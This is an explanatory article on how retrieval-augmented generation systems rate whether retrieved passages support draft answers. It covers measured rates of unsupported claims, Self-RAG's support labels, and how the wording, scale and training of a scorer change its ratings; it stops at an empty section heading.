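# Rating how well retrieved passages support a draft answer in retrieval-augmented generation

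## Unsupported answers and the idea of rating the evidence

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question after receiving passages fetched from a document collection or the web. Search engines and legal research services use RAG so that answers can draw on current or specialised text and readers can follow citations to their sources. RAG reduces false statements but does not eliminate them. One remedy is to have a model rate how well each retrieved passage supports a draft answer before the user sees anything.

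In *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of commercial legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) explain RAG with the example of asking a model what year the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case. A model without documents has to answer from what its parameters retain from training. That works for a famous case, but for an obscure one the model may give a realistic year that is wrong. In tests that the firm Artificial Analysis published in October and November 2026, leading models still guessed on 4% to 59% of the questions they could not answer correctly, depending on the model.

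A RAG system instead retrieves a source before it answers. It might search a legal database for the case name and find the record "Brown v. Board of Education, 347 U.S. 483, decided May 17, 1954". The system reads the record only in the sense that the software places it in the prompt beside the question and the model processes the two together. The model then answers, "The Court decided *Brown* in 1954", usually with a link to the record.

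### Why passages in the prompt are not enough

A model's answer may not follow the retrieved passage. The passage changes the probabilities of the words that come next, but so does the model's training. *SELF-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) attributes the problem to developers not having explicitly trained the models of the time to use and follow facts from the supplied passages.

Sometimes the model ignores the retrieved passages. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product that Magesh and colleagues tested, answered that courts judge abortion regulations by the "undue burden" standard, and cited three articles. All three discuss the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to abandon that standard, and one has the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title. If the old rule appeared far more often in a model's training data, the model may repeat it despite the retrieved text.

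A model can also add material that no passage contains. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) examined Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview's advice was to keep the child awake, an instruction that none of the cited pages contained. It presumably came from the model's training data, though nobody outside Google can confirm that.

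An unsupported claim is harder to spot when the cited passage is on the same topic. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, answered that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the online game *Second Life*. The cited passage concerns the same rights, game and lawsuit, but it describes an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game, and the court made no such ruling.

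Better search would prevent only some of these errors. When Magesh and colleagues compared the faulty answers with the retrieved documents, they found that reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's faulty answers and poor retrieval to 20%. For Lexis+ AI, the rival product from LexisNexis, the shares were 28% and 47%. One answer could have several causes. Checking the draft against the retrieved passages could therefore catch errors even when the search finds the right documents.

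### Relevance, support, truth and reliance

What such a check should look for is easy to blur, because four different properties usually occur together.

A passage is relevant if it is useful for the question, whatever the draft contains. Suppose the user asks for both the year and the vote in *Brown*, and the draft reads "1954, by nine votes to none". The database record is relevant because it gives the date, but it doesn't give the vote, so half of the draft lacks support even though all of it is true. Asai and colleagues define a relevance rating as taking the question and the passage as inputs, and a support rating as taking the draft as well. A system can therefore rate relevance as soon as the search returns, but it can rate support only after it has written something.

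A passage supports a draft answer if it establishes what the draft states without relying on outside knowledge. Language researchers call this relation entailment. A text entails a claim if a reader who accepts the text would have to accept the claim too. An entailment model is a classifier that takes a text and a claim and gives the probabilities that the text entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) gives the example of a claim that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed on 10 February 2020. One revision of a Wikipedia paragraph gives the count as 40,625, which entails the claim, and an equally relevant revision gives 40,627, which contradicts it. If the passages neither entail nor contradict a claim, Jenkins and Cardei call it ungrounded, though it may still be true.

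A supported answer can be false. Lexis+ AI made the same mistake about abortion law as Ask Practical Law AI, but its answer matched its source. It relied on *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court has overturned, which describes the undue burden standard from an earlier Supreme Court decision. The Supreme Court had since overruled that earlier decision, so the source's account of the law was out of date. A scorer that compares only the answer with the passage could not detect this error.

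The last property is reliance. An answer relies on a passage if the model drew the answer from it, so that removing the passage would change the answer. The date of *Brown* is so common in training data that a model would very likely produce "1954" even if the record were deleted. The answer would be true and the record would support it, even though the record contributed nothing to it.

There are signs of this in live systems. Agnoli and colleagues graded AI Overviews on health questions for accuracy and completeness, using criteria written by physicians. They found no correlation between an overview's score and the share of its statements that the cited pages supported (0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1), though there was a faint correlation of 0.06 on shorter questions. The 320 overviews with no sources earned 40.4% of the available points, compared with 39.2% for those with sources. One explanation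 is that the model writes from its parameters and the system finds matching citations afterwards. Another is that the retrieved pages are themselves dated or out of line with medical consensus. The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations, which would take an experiment that removes or alters the passages and runs the model again.

### How common unsupported answers are

Magesh and colleagues put 202 legal questions to the commercial tools and scored the answers by hand. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's tool on one in three. All three did better than GPT-4 working without documents. An answer counted as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support the statement attached to it. For example, an answer that said the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage and cited *Miranda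 v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, would count even though the statement is true. A correct answer with no citation counted as incomplete instead. The hallucination rates therefore combine false statements with unsupportive citations. The questions were deliberately hard, and the tests ran between March and May 2024, so the rates describe an earlier generation of products.

The best evidence on current systems concerns Google's AI Overviews, and the measured rates of unsupported claims vary widely. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split overviews from March and April 2026 into 98,020 claims and judged 11.0% of them unsupported. The cited pages did not address 7.0% of all claims, and for another 4.1% they contradicted the claim or one another. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes an analysis for The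 New York Times by Oumi, a company with its own claim-checking model. Oumi found no support for about a third of 4,876 claims. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that 43% of cited health statements were unsupported, with a range of roughly 31% to 55%, after correcting for their automatic checker's errors. A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

Part of the spread comes from differences in the questions. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, half of them about sport, while Agnoli and colleagues used long health queries. The rules for what counts as evidence matter at least as much. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited, whereas Oumi looked only at the fragment a citation linked to. A longer text offers more places to find support.

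The share of claims counted as unsupported depends on how strict the rating is. One overview put the end of the 2026 Oscars at around 10:30 p.m., but the cited pages gave that time only for the previous year's ceremony, along with a typical running length. Xu and colleagues labelled the claim "vague" and counted it as supported. Counting every vague claim as unsupported would have raised their figure from 11.0% to 15.4%. The checker in the health study erred on the strict side, finding support for 54% of a sample of 100 statements where human coders found it for 67%.

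A single rate therefore means little without the rules used to count unsupported claims, but even under the most lenient rules about one claim in ten is unsupported. The problem is worse for whole answers, because one unsupported claim is enough to keep an answer from being fully supported. In Oumi's analysis, 91% of overviews gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Google objected that the test questions, from a public set called SimpleQA, are unlike real searches and that some of the reference answers are wrong. Wrong reference answers would distort the 91%, but they don't affect whether a linked fragment supports a sentence.

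A newer model did not improve support in one small comparison. On 158 questions that Webb reports for both versions, the share of correct overviews rose from 89% to 94% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

Systems other than Google's also give unsupported answers. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that about 30% of the medical statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support, and that nearly half of its responses contained at least one unsupported statement. Agents that search at length and write reports may do better. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which their citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%.

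### From human raters to self-checks

At first, people rated how well answers were supported. In 2022, Menick and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained a model to answer with quotations from web pages. They asked human raters whether each answer was "supported and plausible", meaning that the quotation supported it and that it was a plausible reply to the question. Human raters can grade a test set, but they cannot check the answer to every live query.

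In *Retrieving Supporting Evidence for Generative Question Answering*, Huo, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2023) had the model itself rate the evidence. They had gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model now long obsolete, answer 6,980 search questions from memory. They then searched for a passage using each question and its answer together, and showed the model its answer beside the retrieved passage. The prompt asked for a "Yes" if the evidence supported the answer and a "No" otherwise, with a short explanation. In a variant, the model broke its answer into factual statements, checked each one against a passage retrieved for it and edited those that failed.

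The model verified its answers with an accuracy of over 80%, but a manual check of a random sample found wrong answers that had passed verification. The model could also be too strict about the passages. When the question was which spreadsheet function counts cells that meet several conditions, the search returned a passage that named the correct function, COUNTIFS, but the model rejected the passage because it also described other functions.

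In that design, retrieval is used only to check an existing answer. Self-RAG, which Asai and colleagues published later in 2023, also uses the passages to write the answer. Its model is trained to output reflection tokens, special symbols that record its judgements, among ordinary words. Before each sentence, the model decides whether to retrieve. If it retrieves, it processes the passages separately and in parallel. For each one, it rates the relevance, writes a candidate sentence, and labels that sentence as fully supported, partially supported or not supported. It also rates the usefulness of the response from 1 to 5, and keeps the sentence that ranks highest across all these ratings. In the paper's example, the model rejects one passage as irrelevant, writes a partially supported sentence from another, and keeps the sentence that is fully supported by its passage.

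### The loop in five steps

Later systems vary the details, but most share one sequence. The question about the year and vote in *Brown* can run through it.

1. Retrieve. The search returns the database record with the date, a page that calls the Court's decision unanimous, and an article on school buses.
2. Draft. The model writes a provisional answer: "The Court decided *Brown* in 1954, by nine votes to none."
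3. Rate. A scorer, which may be the same model or another one, compares the draft with each passage. The record supports the year. The second page comes close on the vote, but "unanimous" establishes only that nobody dissented; that nine justices sat is outside knowledge. The article supports neither claim.
4. Select. The system keeps the record and the second page, and drops the article.
5. Finalise. The model rewrites the answer to fit what it has: "The Court decided *Brown* unanimously in 1954", with a citation for each part. Had the second page been missing, the system could have cut the vote, searched again or declined to give it.

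Systems differ most in what they use the ratings to choose. Self-RAG writes one candidate sentence per passage, so it uses the ratings to choose a sentence and its source together. A system that writes a single draft from all the passages uses the ratings to decide which passages to cite and which claims to keep. Checking each claim separately is more precise but requires more comparisons. For example, checking four claims against five passages takes twenty.

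The rating itself can be a word, such as "partially", or a number. To get a number, many systems use token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt or the training has set up a choice between a few labels, software can read off the probability of each label instead of waiting to see which one the model prints. Asai and colleagues take the probability of the most desirable label and divide it by the total for all labels of that type:

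support score = p(fully) / [p(fully) + p(partially) + p(none)]

If the three labels have probabilities of 0.60, 0.15 and 0.05, and the remaining 0.20 is spread over tokens that are not labels, the score is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75. The printed label would be "fully" both for this draft and for one that scores 0.98, but the score distinguishes them. It measures how strongly the scorer favours a label. To find out whether the passages really support three out of four drafts that score 0.75, developers have to compare scores with human judgements.

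## Writing the prompt that asks for a support rating

The meaning of a support score depends on the prompt used to produce it. A developer must decide what the scorer judges, which text it compares that with, what scale it uses, and how software converts the reply into a number. Published systems differ on all of these, and the same draft can pass or fail depending on the prompt.

### What the scorer judges

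Judging the whole answer at once takes the fewest model calls. Huo and colleagues did this in their yes/no check, but neither "Yes" nor "No" fits an answer that the evidence only partly supports. One answer about how Van Gogh painted listed thick impasto (paint in heavy layers), strong colours, working outdoors and drawing on his emotions. The passage covered only the impasto. Answers like this one, with evidence for only some of their assertions, were the main cause of wrong "Yes" ratings.

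Their claim-by-claim variant had the model label each factual claim "Supported", "Contradictory" or "Neither". This can locate the unsupported part of a mixed answer, but the list of claims can be flawed. From the answer that Andra Day sings "Rise Up", the model extracted three claims: that the song exists, that there is a singer named Andra Day, and that she performs the song. If someone else sang it, two of the three claims would still be supported, and a system reporting the share of supported claims would show 67%.

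A claim can also be unclear outside the answer, for example when it begins with "he" or "it". Asai and colleagues avoid this by judging one sentence at a time and including the preceding sentences in the prompt. A sentence may still contain several claims, so their scale needs a middle label for partial support.

Very short answers have the opposite problem, because a bare "yes" to a medical question contains almost nothing to compare with a passage. *PAVE* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a short rationale with each draft, and the scorer judges the two together.

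### What the scorer compares it with

Asai and colleagues rate a sentence against one passage at a time, which makes it easy to see which passage to cite. But if one passage gives the date of a ruling and another gives the vote, neither will get the top rating for a sentence that states both, even though the two passages together fully support it.

*BeliefRAG* (Pu, 2026) puts up to eight passages in a single call and gets one support value for the whole set. This accounts for passages that support the answer jointly and requires fewer calls, but the value doesn't show which passage the support came from.

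Huang and colleagues first have a model turn the passages into short facts that bear on the question, so that a rule, its condition and its exception become separate statements. The model drafts the answer from those facts, and the scorer compares the draft with the same list. They tested the method with GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, on 1,000 questions from SQuAD, a test whose answers are short phrases from a given text. The full method got 95.1% right. Scoring drafts against the raw passages got 63.6% right, hardly better than the 62.4% without any check. The difference was much smaller on PubMedQA, where the answer to a biomedical question is yes, no or maybe. Extracted facts got 73.3% right there, and raw passages got 71.9%.

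The SQuAD gain is hard to attribute to better ratings. On 100 questions with outputs from both versions, the median answer shrank from 71 tokens to 2, so much of the gain may come from answers matching the form the test expects. The two versions also used different text to draft answers, so the comparison cannot isolate how the extracted facts affected the scorer.

A rationale can replace the passages. In *Speculative RAG* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a small model drafts an answer from a few documents and writes a rationale that condenses the evidence for it. A larger model then judges the draft against the rationale, without the documents. When Wang and colleagues gave the larger model the documents instead, accuracy fell by 0.16 percentage points on trivia questions and 0.51 on health claims, and each query took 10% to 12% longer.

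A model that extracts facts or writes rationales may add a detail from its training, and a scorer given only that output has no passage to check the detail against. The accuracy figures don't measure how often this happens, because an answer can be correct even when its rationale contains something the documents do not. When the goal is to catch unsupported claims, it is safer to give the scorer the original passages.

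### The three-level instruction in Self-RAG

Asai and colleagues print the full instruction with which they collected support labels from GPT-4. GPT-4 received the user's request, the evidence, the output sentence and any preceding sentences, and chose one of three labels:

- **Fully supported:** the evidence supports all the information in the output. This applies only when "the output and part of the evidence are almost identical".
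- **Partially supported:** the evidence supports the output to some extent, but the output contains major information that the evidence does not discuss.
- **No support / Contradictory:** the output ignores the evidence, has nothing to do with it, or contradicts it.

The definition of "fully supported" contains two tests, one of meaning and one of wording, which can give different results. "Nobody on the Court dissented" follows from "The decision was unanimous", but the sentences share almost no words. A strict wording test leaves the scorer less room for doubtful inferences, but it also rejects fair paraphrases.

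"Partially supported" depends on what counts as major. A sentence with one minor unsupported detail fits neither of the upper labels, because not everything in it is supported but the unsupported part isn't major. The instruction also gives an example in which the user asks about two concepts and the evidence discusses only one, and GPT-4 should then choose "partially". That is right if the output covers both concepts, but if it covers only the one in the evidence, the output is fully supported and the problem is that it's incomplete.

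The lowest label covers both passages that don't address the draft's claim and passages that contradict it, although the first are a reason to look further and the second are a reason to doubt the draft. Huo and colleagues gave the two cases separate labels, but their older model had trouble applying them. It labeled a passage about forensic pathologists' pay "Contradictory" to a claim about dentists' pay, but its explanation was that the evidence was not relevant, which is the prompt's definition of "Neither".

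Asai and colleagues end their prompt by telling GPT-4 to check only whether the evidence supports the output, without using outside knowledge to judge whether the output is true. They also tell it to disregard whether the output follows the user's instructions. A scorer that used outside knowledge could approve a true sentence that no passage contains, and the reader would get a citation that does not support it.

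A model can't obey such a ban completely, since it needs knowledge from training to process the passage. In the *Brown* example, the scorer could use the meaning of "unanimous" but not the number of justices. *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) allows more. Its prompt, which grades answers about workplace emails, tells the scorer to mark common knowledge and trivially true statements as supported. An answer then loses no points for a sentence that nobody would think to cite. But the scorer has to decide what counts as common knowledge, and a model has seen far more facts in training than most readers know.

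### A demonstration that breaks its own rules

Prompts often include a demonstration, a solved case for the model to imitate. Asai and colleagues' printed demonstration for support is about word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. The output sentence lists sentiment analysis, text classification, predicting the next word, and understanding synonyms and analogies as uses for embeddings. The evidence lists syntactic parsing, sentiment analysis, next-token prediction and analogy detection, and the label is "Fully supported".

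Text classification and synonyms are both missing from the evidence. If these two uses out of five count as major information, the label should be "partially supported" under the instruction's definitions.

The explanation printed with the label makes the mistake easier to trace. According to the explanation, the evidence mentions all the applications. It then lists four, including syntactic parsing, which is not in the output. The list comes from the evidence, but a proper check would take each item in the output and look for it in the evidence.

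The prompt forbids outside knowledge, so the label can't be justified by the fact that sentiment analysis is a kind of text classification. That fact wouldn't account for the synonyms either.

Models learn a task from demonstrations as well as from rules. A scorer could learn from this demonstration that a list passes if most of its items match, or that a shared topic and a few shared terms are enough. A support check is most useful in these cases, because a citation on the right topic looks convincing. It is unclear how far the demonstration shifted GPT-4's labels.

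Asai and colleagues could have built better demonstrations from another of their prompts, used to decide whether the system should retrieve more text. That prompt pairs the same output sentence with a shorter passage that only defines word embeddings. The correct reply there is to retrieve, because the passage doesn't discuss applications. In the support prompt, that pair could illustrate "no support", the longer passage could illustrate "partially supported", and a version of the longer passage that added text classification and synonyms could illustrate "fully supported". All three examples would share the same output sentence and topic, so the model would have to compare the details to label them correctly.

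### Yes or no, one number, or several

Wang and colleagues get the rating by asking the model one question: "Do you think the explanation supports the answers?" The model may reply "Yes" or "No", and the score is the probability of "Yes". They also tried three other wordings and a version of the system without the question.

| Question to the scorer | Accuracy, trivia questions | Accuracy, health claims |
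|---|---|---|
| Do you think the explanation supports the answers? | 74.24% | 76.60% |
| Does the rationale support the answer? | 74.22% | 76.09% |
| What do you think about the rationale? A good one? | 74.25% | 75.79% |
| Is the rationale good enough to support the answer? | 74.39% | 76.29% |
| No question | 72.36% | 75.68% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the wording makes little difference, which is fair for the trivia questions. On the health claims, however, the rating question adds only 0.92 points of accuracy, and the wording that never mentions support loses 0.81 of those points. Differences this small could be due to chance. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of a prompt, because the system uses the score, along with others, to pick the best of several drafts. A wording could therefore lower every draft's score without changing which one is picked.

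Huang and colleagues ask for a number from 0 to 1. A value near 1 means the answer follows directly from the extracted facts or is strongly supported by them. A lower value can mean weak support, a contradiction or a missing condition. A number can express degrees of support that "Yes" and "No" cannot, but several problems get the same low score.

Pu separates them. One call returns four numbers from 0 to 1 and a list, in JSON, a text format that software can parse:

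- **Support:** how far the evidence entails the draft, or a complete answer if there is no draft yet.
- **Conflict:** the strongest contradiction, either between two passages or between a passage and the draft.
- **Gap:** the share of the facts needed for the question that the evidence does not yet support.
- **Uncertainty:** how unsure a careful reader of the evidence alone would remain about the answer.
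- **Passages to drop:** those that are off topic, redundant or misleading.

The support and gap ratings can both be high. If the user asks for the year and the vote in *Brown*, and the draft gives only the year, a passage with the date fully supports the draft, but half of the question is unanswered. A separate conflict rating is also useful, though rarely needed. In Pu's tests, an alarm based on it went off in 72% of cases with deliberately false evidence and in 8% of ordinary questions. Several of the other measures overlapped.

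The list of passages to drop needs more care than the numbers. A passage marked "redundant" may independently confirm a claim. If the draft seems plausible, the scorer may mark a passage that contradicts it as "misleading", and once the software removes that passage, the next call's input will no longer show the conflict.

### Stated numbers and token probabilities

The scorers from Pu and from Huang and colleagues write their scores as text. A model writes "0.8" because those characters are a likely continuation, as with any other text, so there is no guarantee that 80% of drafts scored 0.8 are supported.

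A token probability, like the one behind Self-RAG's score, can distinguish drafts that would get the same label. But the probability of a label doesn't measure how much of the draft the passage supports. For example, a scorer may assign 99% probability to "partially supported" when the passage supports half of a sentence.

The formula in the previous section would give that sentence a score near 0, because it counts only the probability of "fully". In their appendix, Asai and colleagues give half credit for partial support:

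support score = [p(fully) + 0.5 × p(partially)] / [p(fully) + p(partially) + p(none)]

The draft that scored 0.75 before now scores 0.84. A sentence scores about 0.5 if the scorer confidently labels it "partially supported", but also if the scorer is split evenly between "fully" and "none". Software that keeps only the final number cannot distinguish the two cases.

Wang and colleagues use the probability of "Yes" as the score, without dividing it by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the model puts some probability on a lower-case "yes" or on an opening phrase, the score falls for reasons unrelated to support. Dividing by the combined probability, as Asai and colleagues do, removes most of that effect.

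Sutradhar and colleagues have the scorer label each claim, then add the number of supported claims to half the number of partially supported ones and divide by the total number of claims. Depending on the method, a score of 0.75 could mean that three claims out of four passed, that a scorer gave "Yes" three times the probability of "No", or that a model wrote "0.75", so a cut-off that works for one method will not carry over to another.

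Stated numbers can also change without new relevant evidence. In one run that Pu describes, the question was which English group a drummer on the Private Music label had belonged to. One passage named Ringo Starr, but none linked him to the Beatles. Another search added three irrelevant passages, yet the stated gap fell from about 0.70 to 0.60.

Repeating a call may give a different reply. Developers often set the temperature, which controls randomness in the choice of tokens, to zero so that the model always chooses the most likely one. On the server Pu used, one prompt still produced two different outputs in eight repeats at that setting, and an audit of 5,341 repeats with another model found 58 mismatches.

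Probabilities are harder to use with reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. By the time such a model writes "Yes", its reasoning has usually determined the answer, so the probability of that word tends to be close to 1 whether the support is strong or weak.

Some providers do not return token probabilities at all. There are several ways around this:

- **Repeat the question.** The developer runs the same yes/no prompt many times with some randomness and takes the share of "Yes" replies. This also suits reasoning models, since each run reasons afresh. It is expensive and coarse: with 20 calls and a true share of 0.75, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 20), or about 0.10.
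- **Count claims.** One structured call can label every claim in the draft, and the share that passes is a graded score.
- **Use another scorer.** A model that the developer runs on their own hardware gives access to its probabilities, though the ratings are then that model's and not those of the model that wrote the draft.
- **Adjust the stated numbers.** The developer collects examples with known outcomes and fits a formula that maps the ratings to a probability.

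Pu used the last approach, fitting the ratings to whether the model could answer correctly from the information it had. The fitting reduced the largest difference in median combined score between six sets of questions from 0.35 to 0.05. A developer can therefore use one cut-off across the sets, but the fitted score predicts correct answers, which the model may partly produce from memory. To get a probability of support, a developer has to fit the formula to human judgements of support.

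### How the scale and the wording shift ratings

Two studies from 2026 tested rating scales directly, though on tasks other than passage support. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models rate the same items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. After conversion to a common scale, the ratings nearly matched on tasks with fairly clear criteria, such as how similar two sentences are in meaning, but diverged on the quality of chat replies and summaries. Twelve people also rated 150 of the items, and the models' ratings were closest to theirs on the 0-to-5 scale and furthest from them on the 0-to-10 scale. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the number of available steps does not explain the difference.

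In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) used ten newer reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. The finer scales did slightly better. After conversion to a seven-point scale, the average error was 0.44 points for ratings from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, and 0.55 for ratings from 1 to 7 or −3 to 3. On the −3 to 3 scale, the models overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, probably because zero suggests "neutral" and not the middle of the range. Longer prompts that explained the values reduced this overrating.

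The two studies give conflicting evidence on whether a short scale or a fine one is better. They used different models and tasks, and Li and colleagues turned reasoning off. Neither result justifies using one range for all support ratings. The toxicity result is more useful because it suggests that models apply a default meaning to a number unless the prompt defines it. On a 0-to-1 support scale, the prompt has to specify whether 0 means that the passage contradicts the draft or just doesn't address it.

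Another of Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tasks is closer to a support check. The scorer received a difficult question, a model's answer and the correct answer, and had to decide whether the model's answer was right. Scorers were correct 96.5% of the time on average, and the level of detail in the prompt rarely affected their accuracy. However, the share of errors that came from accepting a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points when the prompt included detailed instructions and examples. Switching models changed that share by up to 56.1 points.

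These shifts involve few answers. At 96.5% accuracy, a scorer makes about 21 errors on the 600 test items, so a shift of 28.9 points means about six answers move from wrongly accepted to wrongly rejected. The effect could be larger with retrieved passages, which are longer and messier than a verified answer. The direction of the shift still matters to a developer who would rather reject a good draft than accept an unsupported one.

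It is less clear whether a scorer should give its reasons before its rating. Asai et al., Huo et al. and Sutradhar et al. all put the explanation after the label in their prompts. A model without hidden reasoning writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the label cannot change it. In the dentists' pay example, the model wrote "contradictory" before explaining that the evidence was irrelevant. Putting the explanation first would let the model use it to choose the label, with little extra computation.

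The order of the explanation and the label probably matters less for reasoning models, since they reason before writing either. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that lowering the reasoning effort from medium to low changed neither accuracy nor leniency. They did not compare putting the explanation before the label with putting it after. Their most detailed prompt included a step-by-step procedure, but it also added principles and more examples, so its effect may not come from the procedure alone.

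Neither study varied the order of retrieved passages. Both cite earlier work in which models favoured a response because of its position, so ratings from a prompt that holds eight passages may also depend on their order. Developers can test for this by shuffling the passages and counting how many ratings change. Rating one passage per call avoids the problem.

### One draft under five prompts

The earlier draft, "The Court decided *Brown* in 1954, by nine votes to none", shows how ratings can differ between these prompts. The three passages retrieved for it were the record with the date, the page that describes the decision as unanimous, and the article on school buses. The ratings below illustrate what each prompt's wording implies and are not model outputs.

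| Prompt | What the scorer compares | Plausible rating |
|---|---|---|
| Asai and colleagues | The sentence with each passage in turn | Record: partially supported. "Unanimous" page: partially supported. Bus article: no support. |
| Sutradhar and colleagues | Each claim with all the passages | Year: supported. Vote: supported if nine justices is common knowledge, otherwise partially supported. Score: 1.0 or 0.75. |
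| Wang and colleagues | The draft with a rationale | Probability of "Yes": 0.95 if the rationale mentions nine justices, 0.70 if it has only "unanimous". |
| Huang and colleagues | The draft and its rationale with extracted facts | 1.0 if the facts include "All nine justices agreed", 0.8 if they have only "unanimous". |
| Pu | The draft with all the passages | Support 0.8, conflict 0, uncertainty 0.1. Gap 0 or 0.5, depending on whether "unanimous" answers the question about the vote. Drop the bus article. |

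Under the three-level prompt, no passage gets a "fully supported" rating, although the record and the "unanimous" page together cover everything except the number of justices. A system that accepted only fully supported sentences would reject the draft. If it first split the sentence into separate claims, the record would support the year, and only the vote would remain in doubt.

If the prompt includes a rationale or extracted facts, the rating depends on what another model wrote beforehand. For example, "All nine justices agreed" is true, but neither passage contains it. If the other model includes that claim in the rationale or the list of facts, the scorer is likely to give the draft a high score.

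A page might instead refer to "the *Brown* decision of 1955". The Court did issue a second ruling that year, on how schools should carry out the first. The three-level prompt would give this page the same label as the bus article, because it uses one label for both irrelevance and contradiction. In Wang and colleagues' system, the larger model receives the 1955 date only if the rationale includes it. A single score from 0 to 1 may fall without showing why. With Pu's prompt, the scorer would record the clash as a conflict but might also list the page as misleading. Dropping the page would be right here because it concerns a different ruling, but the scorer could only establish that using outside knowledge, which the prompt forbids.

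## Training a model to rate its own sentences

A prompted scorer can start only after a draft exists, and each rating requires another model call. Developers can avoid both problems by training the model that writes the answer to output a support label right after each sentence. Self-RAG works this way, and several later systems build on it.

### What training saves

A model trained to rate its own sentences generates one extra token per support rating. A prompted scorer requires a call for each rating, and each call reprocesses a passage and a sentence that the writing model has already processed. If a system drafts a version of each of four sentences from each of five passages, that takes 20 calls.

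Training a model to rate its own sentences also reduces waiting time. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent-based RAG systems, estimates that a separate verification stage roughly doubles the time per answer, because verification cannot begin until the first draft is complete.

Rating each sentence as soon as it is written can also change what the model writes next. If the first sentence gives the wrong year for a ruling, later sentences may build on that error, but the system can discard the bad sentence before it writes the next.

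Asai and colleagues chose not to ask GPT-4 for ratings every time their system ran, because of the fees and because relying on a proprietary model makes results harder to reproduce.

### The four reflection tokens

Self-RAG's model learns four types of label, each with its own inputs:

| Type | What the model judges | Inputs | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Whether a search would help | Question and any text so far | Yes, no, continue |
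| Relevance | Whether the passage is useful for the question | Question and passage | Relevant, irrelevant |
| Support | Whether the passage establishes the sentence | Question, passage and sentence | Fully supported, partially supported, no support or contradictory |
| Usefulness | Whether the response is helpful and informative | Question and response | 1 to 5 |

"Continue" means the model can keep using the passage it already has. The usefulness rating ignores factual accuracy, so a false answer can still get a 5.

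The relevance label comes before the sentence and can affect its wording, while the support label comes after and can affect only whether the system keeps the sentence and what text follows it.

### From GPT-4's labels to a single model

In the first of two training stages, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 label samples of text, using a separate instruction for each type of label. After discarding replies in the wrong format, they had 11,181 labels for support, 19,317 for relevance, 12,594 for retrieval and 3,831 for usefulness. They then trained a critic, a copy of Meta's small Llama 2 7B model, to predict the labels. On held-out examples, the critic gave the same support label as GPT-4 93.5% of the time.

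The second stage produces the generator, the model that answers users. Its training data consists of 145,619 questions and instructions with existing answers. About 63% come from general instruction sets, which include requests such as writing a poem, so the generator also sees cases where a search is pointless. The critic annotates each answer as follows:

1. It decides whether the answer needs retrieval at all. If not, it adds only a usefulness rating.
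2. If so, a search engine looks for passages using the question and the complete answer.
3. Software splits the answer into sentences, and the critic decides which of them need a passage.
4. For each of those sentences, the critic rates the relevance and support of the candidate passages.
5. The software inserts one passage with its labels. It takes the highest-ranked passage that is relevant and at least partially supports the sentence, or a random one if none qualifies.

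The generator then trains on the annotated answers by ordinary next-token prediction. Training maximises log p(y, r | x), where x is the question, y the answer text and r the reflection tokens. This raises the probability of each word and each label, given everything before it. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, excludes the passages, so the generator learns to use them as context without learning to write them, since the search engine will supply them. After training, the system no longer needs the critic.

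The annotation procedure may leave too few unsupported sentences in the training data for the generator to learn to recognise them all. The software started with existing answers and searched for passages to fit them, so an unsupported sentence stays in the data mainly when the search found nothing better. In use, the generator has to rate its own sentences against whatever the search returns, including many poor passages.

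### A training example with its labels

One of the printed examples starts from an instruction to identify the two types of computer memory. In paraphrase, the annotated answer runs:

1. The retrieval label is "yes". A passage follows that describes memory as circuits storing information for immediate use.
2. The passage gets the label "relevant". The first sentence of the answer explains that primary memory, or main memory, is the memory a computer can directly access and manipulate. Its label is "fully supported".
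3. The retrieval label is "yes" again. The new passage, about semiconductor memory, lists primary storage as an example of volatile memory.
4. This passage is also "relevant". The next sentence describes primary memory as quick to access but volatile, so that it loses its data when the power goes off. Its label is "partially supported".
5. After the remaining text comes a usefulness rating of 5.

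The second support label is right, because the passage as printed does not explain that volatile memory needs power. The first is more lenient than GPT-4's instruction, which reserved "fully supported" for sentences almost identical to part of the evidence. "Directly access and manipulate" is at best a paraphrase of "immediate use". The generator never receives that instruction, so it learns what "fully supported" means from labels like this one.

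### New domains and sets of passages

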